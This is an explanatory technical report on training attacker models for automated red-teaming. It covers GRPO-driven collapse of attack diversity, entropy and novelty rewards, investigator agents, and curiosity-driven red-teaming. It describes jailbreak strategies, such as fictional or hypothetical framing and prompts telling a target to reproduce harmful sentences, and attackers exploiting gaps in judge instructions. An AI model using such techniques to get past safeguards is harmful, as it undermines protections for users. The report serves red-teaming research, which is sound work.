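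Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. But it may be slow when rewards are equal, because the advantages shrink towards zero as the failures disappear, and a KL penalty pulls the proportions back towards the reference model's. In one of their experiments, a policy trained on a grid with four regions of equally high reward still put most of its probability on one of them.

Language models show the same pattern. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a set of problems with many correct solutions and a checker that records which solution the model found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem with three training methods, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out programming problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

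Lost solutions are hard to recover because a solution that becomes rare seldom appears in the samples, so training has little chance to reinforce it. When the researchers stored one example of every solution found and trained on them equally, both accuracy and variety improved. This supports their explanation, since training on them equally removes the advantage that common solutions have.

### What GRPO adds

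Many recent attackers, including Tava's, train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of test cases, like the group training described earlier, and divides each difference by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes test cases with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the advantage depends only on the share $p$ of the group that succeeded. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works it out as

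$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

GRPO puts a lot of weight on rare successes. If one test case in a group of sixteen succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, while each failure gets −0.26. If eight succeed, the values are 1 and −1. This helps an attacker that rarely succeeds early in training, but it also strongly reinforces whichever attack happens to work first. The advantage is the same whether a success is new or the attacker has written it many times before.

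Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for large groups this division has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by σ, the standard deviation of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is the success rate, so σ is never more than 0.5. The effective penalty weight is therefore at most half the weight the tester chose, and it shrinks further as the success rate approaches 0 or 100%.

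GRPO also usually estimates the penalty in a way that changes the shape of the solution. Vojnovic and Yun find that, for large groups, training settles at a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1 - \dfrac{R(x) - \bar{R}}{\beta\sigma}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average reward. In the three-family example, the best family gets about 58% of the output at β = 0.2 and 94% at β = 0.02. GRPO thus concentrates more than the exponential formula at the higher weight and less at the lower one, though 94% is still a narrow attacker.

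### Attack diversity retention in three runs

In two studies, Tava looked for this narrowing in red-teaming itself. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that GRPO narrowed the range of attacks from an attacker trained alongside its target. Tava tried to reproduce that result, using a criterion fixed in advance.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target was Phi-4-mini-instruct, a smaller model from Microsoft. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520. Each run trained on 96 of these requests, which Tava calls behaviours, and measured results on 26 others, the development behaviours. In each of twelve rounds, the attacker twice wrote sixteen test cases per training behaviour and learned from the judge's verdicts. The target then trained to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. The KL weight was 0.005,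 low enough that both formulas above give the best of the three example families at least 98% of the output.

After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight test cases for each development behaviour. Let $d_b(u)$ be the mean embedding distance between the valid test cases for behaviour $b$ after $u$ updates. *Attack diversity retention* is

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

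A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Tava's criterion for narrowing required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 0.75. The attacker also had to remain effective, with a success rate at least ten percentage points above the untrained model's.

Final retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and no interval extended above 0.70, so all three runs met the criterion. None had met it at the earlier checks, after four and eight rounds. Retention had risen to 1.41 after one update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second, so someone who stopped that early could have concluded that training increases variety.

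Successful attacks also shifted toward requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals, which made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three, pooled over the runs. The close agreement between the runs is encouraging, but they all used the same 26 development behaviours, so the agreement may not carry over to other requests.

### A frozen target and a slower attacker

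The first study couldn't explain the narrowing, because all three runs used the same set-up. The target was learning to refuse successful attacks, so the attacker might have narrowed because fewer attacks still worked. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing three versions of the experiment. One trained the target as before, another kept it frozen, and the third trained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates below are against the untrained target.

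| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Halved learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Retention after 24 updates, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen target than against the co-trained one, but by 24 updates the two attackers were about equally narrow. Narrowing evidently doesn't require a changing target, which may have delayed it here. Halving the learning rate also delayed narrowing, but that attacker took longer to learn to succeed too. After twelve updates it had kept nearly all its variety, partly because it had not yet learned much.

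Each version was run only once, so the timing is uncertain. The co-trained and frozen versions were set up identically until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. Tava also planned only the first twelve updates in advance and extended the runs after seeing the results, so the results after the twelfth update are exploratory.

### Six candidate causes

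The second study also examined six possible causes of the narrowing, using records from the new runs and the three earlier ones.

| Candidate cause | Expected result if it were the main cause | What Tava found |
|---|---|---|
| The target adapts | Less narrowing against a frozen target | Narrowing came sooner against the frozen target |
| Some attacks work better than others | Attacks similar to earlier successes succeed more often, even against a frozen target | They did, by 10 to 15 percentage points in all three versions |
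| The reward reinforces what worked | Successful attacks are more alike than the whole pool | They were, from the first batch onwards |
| Each update uses at most 512 examples | The selected examples are more alike than the pool | Their diversity was 98% to 101% of the pool's |
| A few updates are too large | Small updates preserve variety | The run with a halved learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% |
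| The diversity measure is misleading | The fall disappears after adjusting for length | The adjustment reduced the fall but did not remove it |

The second and third causes are consistent with each other and with the theory. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than the valid attacks as a whole for the same behaviours. In the new runs, the average distance between successes was 70% to 93% of the average for the pool. Successes were already closer together in the first batch, which the untrained attacker wrote, so training on success favoured a narrower set of attacks from the start.

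With the co-trained target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks between the seventh and eleventh updates, and in 83% to 88% over the last four. In the last six updates, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The gap is almost the same as in the three-family example, and here too the less successful attacks became much rarer although they still worked about half the time. For part of the run, GRPO gave them a negative advantage on average, which made them less likely.

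The early boost that GRPO gives to rare successes explains only part of the narrowing. In the three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage during the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% during the last three. The attacks kept getting more alike even after that share had fallen.

Tava did not measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely, the step that would connect the second and third causes. In the earlier runs, how overrepresented a family was among successes barely predicted how much it grew in the next batch, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. Repetition could also cause part of the success gap, if an attacker gets better at a pattern by using it more. And a single classifier judged every response, so it may be more likely to count some attacks as successes whether or not they do more harm.

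The retention figures are also less certain than they look. All the distances came from one embedding model. In the second study, attacks grew to between 1.4 and 1.9 times their original length, and at the halved learning rate, adjusting for length removed about half of the apparent loss. That adjustment is as rough as it was in the first study.

A measure based on shared three-word sequences did not fall comparably, staying within 4% of its starting value in every run. It had little ability to detect a fall, because attacks on the same behaviour shared very few of these sequences even at the start. The spread of a single opening is better evidence that the attacks became more alike, because it doesn't depend on the embedding model.

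Neither study changed the reward, which would be the most direct test of Tava's explanation. If rewarding differences between attacks kept them varied at the same success rate, that would be much stronger evidence that the success-only reward caused the repetition.

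## What does maximum-entropy exploration ask of an attacker?

Maximum-entropy exploration rewards the attacker for entropy as well as success, but researchers use "maximum entropy" for two different objectives. *Policy entropy* measures how random the attacker's choice of words is, while *visitation entropy* measures how evenly its test cases spread over different outcomes. An attacker can score very well on policy entropy and still find only one kind of failure.

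### Policy entropy

The standard example of the policy-entropy approach comes from robot control. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trained simulated robots to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \right],$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's situation, or *state*, at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. With this objective, a robot drops clearly bad actions but divides its choices equally among actions that look equally good.

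For an attacker, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The expected entropies of the token choices add up to the entropy of the whole text, so the best policy has the same form as under a KL penalty, but without the reference model:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\alpha}\right).$$

*PISmith* (2026), which trains attackers to write prompt injections, shows how the two objectives are related:

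$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term, the *cross-entropy*, is high when the attacker writes texts that are unlikely under the reference model. A KL penalty therefore already includes an entropy bonus, along with a term that favours ordinary text. *PISmith* drops the cross-entropy term, arguing that a general-purpose model contains no information about effective attacks and that staying close to it limits the attacker. But this term also discourages gibberish. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an entropy of 10.8 *nats* each (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), which no sensible text can match.

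Even when all the texts are sensible, an attacker with higher policy entropy can find fewer kinds of failure. Suppose one attacker always asks the airline's bot the same bereavement question, but signs it with one of 1,000 names chosen uniformly at random. Its entropy is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, and it finds one kind of failure. Another attacker chooses uniformly among ten fixed questions, each of which exposes a different kind of failure. Its entropy is only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

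The entropy of the text $X$ splits into two parts, where $K$ is the kind of failure it causes:

$$H(X) = H(K) + H(X \mid K).$$

The attacker with 1,000 names gets 0 + 6.9, and the one with ten questions gets 2.3 + 0. A tester mainly wants a high $H(K)$, but the bonus weights both parts equally. If one attacker could write all 1,010 texts and they all worked equally well, the policy with the highest entropy would use each text equally often, and 99% of its test cases would be versions of the bereavement question.

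Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar when they trained three attackers for 200 steps, changing only how training handled entropy. The final entropy per token was 1.02 with no entropy control, 1.17 with a method called OPEFO and 1.60 with an entropy bonus. The bonus modestly increased the variety of wording and meaning but lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. The sample attacks written with the bonus had more varied settings, but all of them still placed the harmful request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports the same problem with diversity rewards more generally, since attackers can satisfy them by rewording a few strategies.

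### Visitation entropy

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent should learn in an environment that offers no reward at all. Their answer was to visit every state as evenly as possible. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of visits that policy $\pi$ makes to state $s$, the objective is

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s) \log d_\pi(s).$$

For red-teaming, we can replace states with outcomes, such as kinds of failure. An outcome's share is then the total probability of the texts that lead to it. The entropy over outcomes is 0 for the attacker with 1,000 names and still 2.3 for the one with ten questions.

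Hazan and colleagues' algorithm builds up a *mixture*, a collection of policies with a weight for each. To use the mixture, the agent picks one policy at random according to the weights and follows it throughout. The algorithm starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current mixture and estimate how often it reaches each outcome.
2. Set the reward for each outcome to minus the logarithm of its frequency.
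3. Train a new policy to maximise that reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight $\eta$, and multiply the existing weights by $1 - \eta$.

Suppose the airline's attacker causes failures about bereavement fares, missed connections and lost luggage with frequencies of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The rewards are then about 0.1, 2.4 and 4.6. If the new policy can reliably cause any of the three failures, it will always cause the one about lost luggage. The table shows what happens when $\eta$ is 0.1.

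| | Frequencies (bereavement, connections, luggage) | Rewards for the next policy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.1, 2.4, 4.6 | 0.36 |
| After one round | 0.810, 0.081, 0.109 | 0.2, 2.5, 2.2 | 0.62 |
| After two rounds | 0.729, 0.173, 0.098 | 0.3, 1.8, 2.3 | 0.76 |

The second new policy targets missed connections because luggage failures are no longer the rarest. The entropy keeps rising towards its maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

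The reward $-\log d(s)$ is the derivative of the entropy with respect to $d(s)$, leaving out a constant $-1$ that doesn't affect which policy is best. Finding the best policy for the current derivative and then taking a small step towards it is the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, an optimisation method from 1956.

Keeping the old policies matters because the newest one may cause only one kind of failure. If it replaced the others, the attacker could cause luggage failures in one round and return to bereavement-fare failures in the next. *PIPETTE* guards against the same cycling by rewarding strategies that are missing from a dictionary of known ones. It keeps earlier successful attacks in the data used to update the dictionary, so that the attacker can't earn this reward by returning to an old strategy.

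Hazan and colleagues prove that their mixture can get as close as desired to the highest achievable entropy, but the guarantee has little practical use for a language model. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, they add a small constant to every frequency, which makes the number of rounds in the proof grow with the number of outcomes. For ten outcomes and an error of at most 0.1 nats, their formula gives about 2.2 million rounds, each training a new policy. The formula covers the worst case, and the example above improved much faster.

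The proof also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy each time. An attacker that has never caused a luggage failure can't learn from the reward for one, however large it is. In small environments, Hazan and colleagues address this by having the agent try its least-used action in unfamiliar states. That isn't feasible when there are $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty tokens.

Their experiments used three simulated control tasks, and in each they divided the state space into a grid and counted visits. The hardest task used a four-legged robot whose state was 29 numbers, which they reduced to seven before counting. As they added policies to the mixture, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. They trained each new policy with soft actor-critic, so policy entropy helped the robot learn to reach the places that the visitation objective rewarded.

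Very rare outcomes still add little to visitation entropy. An outcome with a frequency of one in a thousand adds only 0.007 nats. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that a policy trained to maximize this entropy may visit some states with almost no probability. Hazan and colleagues suggest an alternative objective, the cross-entropy from a uniform distribution, which becomes infinite if the agent never reaches one of the listed outcomes. This suits a search for rare failures better, but only when the tester knows that every listed outcome is possible.

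### When nothing repeats exactly

The algorithm needs frequencies, but an attacker seldom writes the same prompt twice, and prompts have no natural grid. One solution is to turn each test case into a vector and estimate how crowded its surroundings are. *CIM* (2022) sets out the reasoning. Take $n$ points and, for point $i$, find the distance $R_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius has volume $V(R_i)$ and contains $k$ of the other points, so the density there is roughly

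$$\hat{f}_i = \frac{k}{n\,V(R_i)}.$$

The entropy is then approximately the average of $-\log \hat{f}_i$, apart from a small correction that depends on $k$.

For example, put 100 points at even intervals along a line of length 1. Away from the ends, each has two neighbours at a distance of 0.01. With $k = 2$, the "ball" is a stretch of line 0.02 long, so the density is $2/(100 \times 0.02) = 1$ and the entropy is 0. If the same points occupy only a tenth of the line, the density rises to 10 and the entropy falls to −2.3. (Entropy can be negative in a continuous space.)

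In $q$ dimensions the volume is proportional to $R_i^q$, so the estimated entropy rises with the average logarithm of the distances $R_i$. This makes it easy to reward individual test cases. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) uses

$$r_i = \log(1 + 2R_i).$$

A test case with $k$ exact duplicates receives no reward, and an isolated one receives the most. A larger $k$ therefore allows more repetition. With $k = 10$, a test case can have nine exact copies and still count as isolated.

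The distances also depend on how an encoder represents each item. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a robot-control method called APT that learns its encoder, and another called RE3 that uses a neural network with random weights. A random network is unlikely to work for prompts, because nothing in it would place two paraphrases close together. A pretrained text encoder is the obvious choice, but the reward would then depend partly on the encoder's sensitivity to length and gibberish, which the attacker may learn to exploit.

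### What counts as an outcome in text

To apply visitation entropy to prompts, a tester must decide which test cases count as the same outcome and how to estimate each outcome's frequency. Both choices leave the attacker a way to score well without exposing new faults.

| Outcome | How to estimate its frequency | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | The attacker's own probability of writing it | Random names look like new outcomes |
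| The prompt's meaning | Distance to nearby prompts in an embedding space | Odd or shorter text can look more varied |
| The strategy | Labels, or a dictionary of known strategies | Several strategies may expose one fault |
| The kind of failure | The judge's labels for the responses | Mistaken labels can create false variety |

If each distinct prompt counts as its own outcome, visitation entropy equals policy entropy. Labelling outcomes by the kind of failure comes closest to what a tester wants, but a kind of failure that nobody has thought of won't have a label.

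The attacker's objective also has to include success. Hazan and colleagues' agent had no task besides exploration, so every state was worth visiting. But most of an airline bot's possible answers are correct, so an attacker that tried to elicit every possible answer equally often would mostly collect correct ones. The simplest fix is to reward rarity only when the judge marks the response as a failure.

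### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, adapted the Frank–Wolfe idea to prompts. Their attacker, which they call an *investigator*, receives a desired response $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ that should make the target produce it. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_1 H(\pi) - \beta_2 H(\pi, p_m),$$

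where $p_m$ is the target model's probability. The first term rewards success, the second rewards entropy and the third penalises prompts that don't read like ordinary text. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the last two terms together are a KL penalty. Raising only $\beta_1$ encourages variety without making gibberish any cheaper.

The researchers first gave the target ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to recover each prompt from the response. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which the investigator wrote several prompts for the same response and learned to prefer those that made the response more likely. With DPO alone, the investigator often relied on a single strategy, telling the target to repeat the response text.

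To get past this trick, Li and colleagues trained further investigators, each starting again from the supervised model. In round $i$, the reward is

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar{\pi}_{i-1}(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2,$$

where $\bar{\pi}_{i-1}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. A prompt that they would probably have written gets a lower reward. When the round ends, the new investigator joins the average.

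The steps match Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, except that a language model can calculate the probability of any prompt. There is no need to count prompts or measure distances between them, and the penalty covers close rewordings that no earlier investigator wrote. But each exact prompt counts as a separate outcome, so a question signed with one of 1,000 random names has a probability of one in a thousand and earns a bonus of $6.9\lambda$, while a question that an earlier investigator always asks earns none.

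The penalty also works poorly when an earlier investigator has collapsed too far, presumably because that investigator gives almost no probability even to slight variations on its usual outputs. Li and colleagues ran 15 iterations of DPO per round in their jailbreaking experiments and found that the best investigator sometimes had very low entropy. They therefore used the version from the second iteration for the penalty, since it tended to have a similar strategy but more varied wording.

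### Did the rounds find different strategies?

The first experiments targeted Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One task was to recover prompts for 4,096 passages of ordinary web-style text. Another was to make the model output 574 specific harmful sentences, with 25 attempts at each. In the web-text column, a log-probability closer to zero is better.

| Investigator | Web text: best log-probability | Web text: entropy | Harmful sentences: success | Harmful sentences: entropy |
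|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −0.84 | 0.90 | 2.6% | 0.35 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.62 | 0.40 | 98.8% | 0.11 |
| Round 2 | −1.07 | 2.58 | 95.3% | 0.48 |
| Round 3 | −0.89 | 1.66 | 97.6% | 0.64 |
| Round 4 | −0.60 | 1.09 | 98.1% | 1.70 |
| All rounds combined | −0.53 | 1.43 | 97.7% | 3.42 |

The investigators did find different strategies on web text. The first repeated the passage, the second listed relevant facts, and the third wrote a natural lead-in. The combined set also beat DPO alone. Li and colleagues continued for nine rounds but saw little further gain after about the fourth.

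The results for harmful sentences are less convincing. Entropy rose sixteenfold between the first and fourth rounds, but the sample prompts from all four rounds contain the sentence and an instruction for the target to reproduce it. Some of the later prompts also contain garbled, repeated words, so much of the extra entropy may be noise in the wording.

The combined figure of 3.42 also can't be on the same scale as the others. The entropy of an equal mixture of four distributions can exceed their average entropy by at most $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, so the combined figure could be at most 2.12 here. The entropies of the individual rounds are a safer comparison.

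On 50 harmful requests, DPO succeeded on 98%, and the investigators from the next three rounds succeeded on 80% to 88%. The combined set succeeded on 98%.

### Hallucinations and other unwanted behaviour

Li and colleagues also looked for behaviours with no exact wording. One model wrote a response that fit a description, and another searched for a prompt that would produce that response. They made 25 attempts per description and counted the method as successful if at least one attempt produced the behaviour.

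The hallucination experiment tested whether the investigator's prompts could make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For example, when asked how matadors provoke a bull, the model suggested that the cape's colour played a part. The supervised investigator succeeded on 81.7% of the false answers, DPO on 83.7% and the combined set on 85.2%.

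Pooling all 75 attempts from three rounds raised the success rate to 93%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that different strategies work on different questions. But 75 attempts from a single investigator would also have succeeded more often than 25, and they do not report that result for comparison. With equal numbers of attempts, the combined set beat DPO by only 1.5 percentage points.

Some successes are not clearly hallucinations. In one example, the prompt was a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the model played along. A judge can reasonably say the response supports the existence of vampires, but the model could equally have been writing fiction on request.

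The other experiment used 3,804 descriptions of behaviour from a psychiatric manual. DPO succeeded on 80.6% and the combined set on 80.7%, so the extra rounds added almost nothing. In the samples, the first two investigators explicitly ask the target to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone with the trait, and the third asks for a casual rewrite of a similar passage. The result is weak evidence of how the target behaves when nobody asks it to play a part.

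Li and colleagues don't give diversity scores for either task. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in both, lower than the 0.5 they used for harmful sentences and the 2.0 for harmful requests. This weaker penalty on earlier strategies may be why the rounds looked so alike.

### Successors in 2026

Several of the same researchers, at the nonprofit lab Transluce, have since searched much more widely. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is a public catalogue of more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, sorted into over 1,300 patterns of behaviour. The researchers used one search that gradually evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk. They then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled more responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost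 all of them. Because the patterns are groups of similar prompts, 1,300 is not a count of separate faults.

Their searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. An early self-harm judge, for example, labeled advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People then reviewed the transcripts over several rounds, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels. An attacker rewarded for finding rare kinds of failure would have the same incentive, because each mistaken label can look like a new kind of failure.

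A tester may sometimes want examples of a failure in the proportions in which the target produces them, rather than an even spread. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson et al., 2026) tests how well various methods reproduce the true distribution of such examples. For comparison, it uses 50 million responses from a small model to each of 20 prompts, labelled for seven simple behaviours, such as using a profanity. The sample is large enough to include real examples even of behaviours that occur once in 100,000 responses.

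None of the methods was both accurate and computationally efficient. Prompting and steering the model barely improved beyond about 100,000 model runs, and fine-tuning on real examples needed about a million to match them. Xun and colleagues did not test the Frank–Wolfe procedure, and their methods sampled responses to fixed prompts instead of searching for new prompts. But one result does support keeping a mixture. Choosing at random among up to 16 of the best system prompts, with more weight on the better ones, covered more of the true distribution than using the single best prompt, and the responses were about as realistic.

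## Does rewarding new prompts widen the search?

A *novelty reward* raises the attacker's score when it writes a test case unlike its earlier ones. In experiments with small models, attackers trained with this reward succeeded about as often as attackers trained only to succeed, and their successful test cases were far more varied. But the reward depends on how the tester measures novelty, and new wording is usually easier to find than a new kind of failure.

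### From counting visits to prediction error

Novelty rewards come from work on video games and other environments where ordinary rewards are rare. The agent's total reward is $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the ordinary reward and $i_t$ is an *exploration bonus*. The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two common versions:

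$$i = \frac{1}{n(s)} \quad \text{or} \quad i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. If the airline's attacker earned $1/\sqrt{n}$ for each topic, its hundredth bereavement question would earn 0.1 and its first luggage question would earn 1.

Counting works almost optimally when there are few states, according to *RLeXplore* (2024), but it does not scale to large state spaces. For prompts, which seldom repeat exactly, almost every count would be 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) proposed *pseudo-counts* for such cases. A model estimates the probability $\psi$ of a state, then trains on that state once more and gives it a new probability $\psi'$. As *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* sets it out, the pseudo-count is

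$$\hat{N}(s) = \frac{\psi(s)\,(1 - \psi'(s))}{\psi'(s) - \psi(s)}.$$

Suppose the model gives a new wording of the bereavement question a probability of 0.02, which rises to 0.0297 after training on it. The pseudo-count is 2, so the attacker earns the same bonus as if it had already asked that exact question twice. A question whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a pseudo-count of 0.01 and earns a large bonus.

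Another approach treats a large prediction error as a sign that a state is new, because a neural network usually predicts better on inputs like those it has trained on. But some things stay unpredictable no matter how often the agent sees them. An agent that gets a bonus when it fails to predict what comes next may keep watching static on a television, which researchers call the *noisy-TV problem*. Similarly, an attacker that got a bonus for surprising responses could keep asking the airline's bot to pick a random number.

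*Random network distillation*, the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids this by choosing something that is always predictable in principle. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each state into a vector, and a second network $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce those vectors for the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

To check that this error tracks familiarity, they trained the second network on images of the digit zero mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. They then tried the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent rewarded only with the bonus found more than half the rooms on the first level. With the game's own rewards added, the best agent often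 found 22 of the 24 rooms.

The size of the bonus varies during training, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running standard deviation. This doesn't solve another problem, described in *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), where the second network eventually generalises so well that the bonus disappears.

### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong and colleagues brought this idea to red-teaming, but they measured novelty by comparing the text of each test case with all the earlier ones. Their attacker maximises

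$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{cos}}(x) \right].$$

| Term | What earns a higher score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score, $R(y)$ | A response that the judge rates as more toxic | 1 |
| KL penalty | Staying close to the pretrained model | 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus | Spreading probability over more texts | 0.01 |
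| Self-BLEU novelty, $B_{\text{BLEU}}$ | Sharing fewer word sequences with earlier test cases | 1 |
| Embedding novelty, $B_{\text{cos}}$ | Lower similarity in meaning to earlier test cases | 1 |

If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all test cases written so far in training, and $\phi$ is an encoder, the embedding term is

$$B_{\text{cos}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x')).$$

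(The paper writes a sum without the division, but its description of the term's range fits an average.)

The total weight on entropy is 0.011, including the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty. The weight on resembling ordinary text is only 0.001, which does little to discourage nonsense. Hong and colleagues therefore added a gibberish penalty when the test cases had to look like a user's instructions. It equals a detector's estimate of the probability that the text is gibberish.

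The novelty terms can outweigh the judge's score. As an example with invented scores, suppose the airline's attacker can choose from three questions and the other terms are too small to matter.

| Question | Judge score | Overlap in wording | Average similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement fares, asked many times | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Lost luggage, asked rarely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
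| A soup recipe, never asked | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The attacker is now more likely to ask about luggage than bereavement, as the tester wanted. But it is even more likely to ask for the soup recipe, although that question reveals nothing about the airline's rules.

### What the novelty terms added

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker and ran each method with three random seeds. In one task, the attacker added a few words to the start of a film review so that the target, a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, would continue it with something toxic. Each run of this task produced 100,000 test cases. In the other task, the attacker wrote instructions for GPT2-alpaca or Dolly-v2-7B, two models trained to follow instructions, and each run produced 40,000 test cases.

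Hong and colleagues compared curiosity-driven training with zero-shot and few-shot prompting, reinforcement learning with only a judge score and KL penalty, and a diversity method from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023). On film reviews, curiosity-driven training succeeded about as often as the other reinforcement learning methods and produced more varied successes. On instructions, it also succeeded more often. The researchers suggest that exploring more helped there because successes were harder to find. Curiosity-driven training also found 196 prompts that led LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic responses, to give responses the judge marked as toxic.

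The comparison with Casper and colleagues' method is less clear. Hong and colleagues attribute that method's repetitive prompts to a reward for varied responses, but in the original paper the reward is for distances between the *prompts* in each batch, measured with the target model's embeddings. If so, the main difference is that curiosity-driven training also compares prompts with those from earlier batches. An attacker rewarded only for variety within each batch can keep earning the full reward by repeating the same varied batch.

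Casper and colleagues' diversity term had a large effect even without memory. Their attacker made GPT-2-xl produce toxic text 31% of the time, compared with under 1% without an attacker. When they removed the diversity term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words and drew no toxic text. In a second experiment, they looked for false statements from GPT-3, and 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical when the term was removed. The prompts still concentrated on a few political subjects when the term was included, and the researchers acknowledge that some collapse remained.

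Hong and colleagues also used the film-review task to check whether simpler changes would have been enough:

- **KL weight.** Raising it increased variety but reduced success, and no setting matched curiosity-driven training on both.
- **Temperature.** Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as high as 2.0 increased variety, but not to the level that the novelty rewards reached at 0.7.
- **Entropy bonus alone.** It slightly increased success and embedding diversity but left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged.
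- **Novelty terms.** Both increased variety, and combining them with the entropy bonus gave the most varied test cases at a similar success rate.

They conclude that methods with a memory of earlier test cases explore better than methods without one. An entropy bonus has no such memory, so it gives the same reward for a random choice no matter how many times the attacker has made it before.

However, these comparisons measure diversity with nearly the same scores that the attacker was trained to increase. The ablation with a Self-BLEU novelty reward is the most convincing because embedding diversity also rose, even though the attacker was not directly rewarded for it.

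### Why an average stops penalising copies

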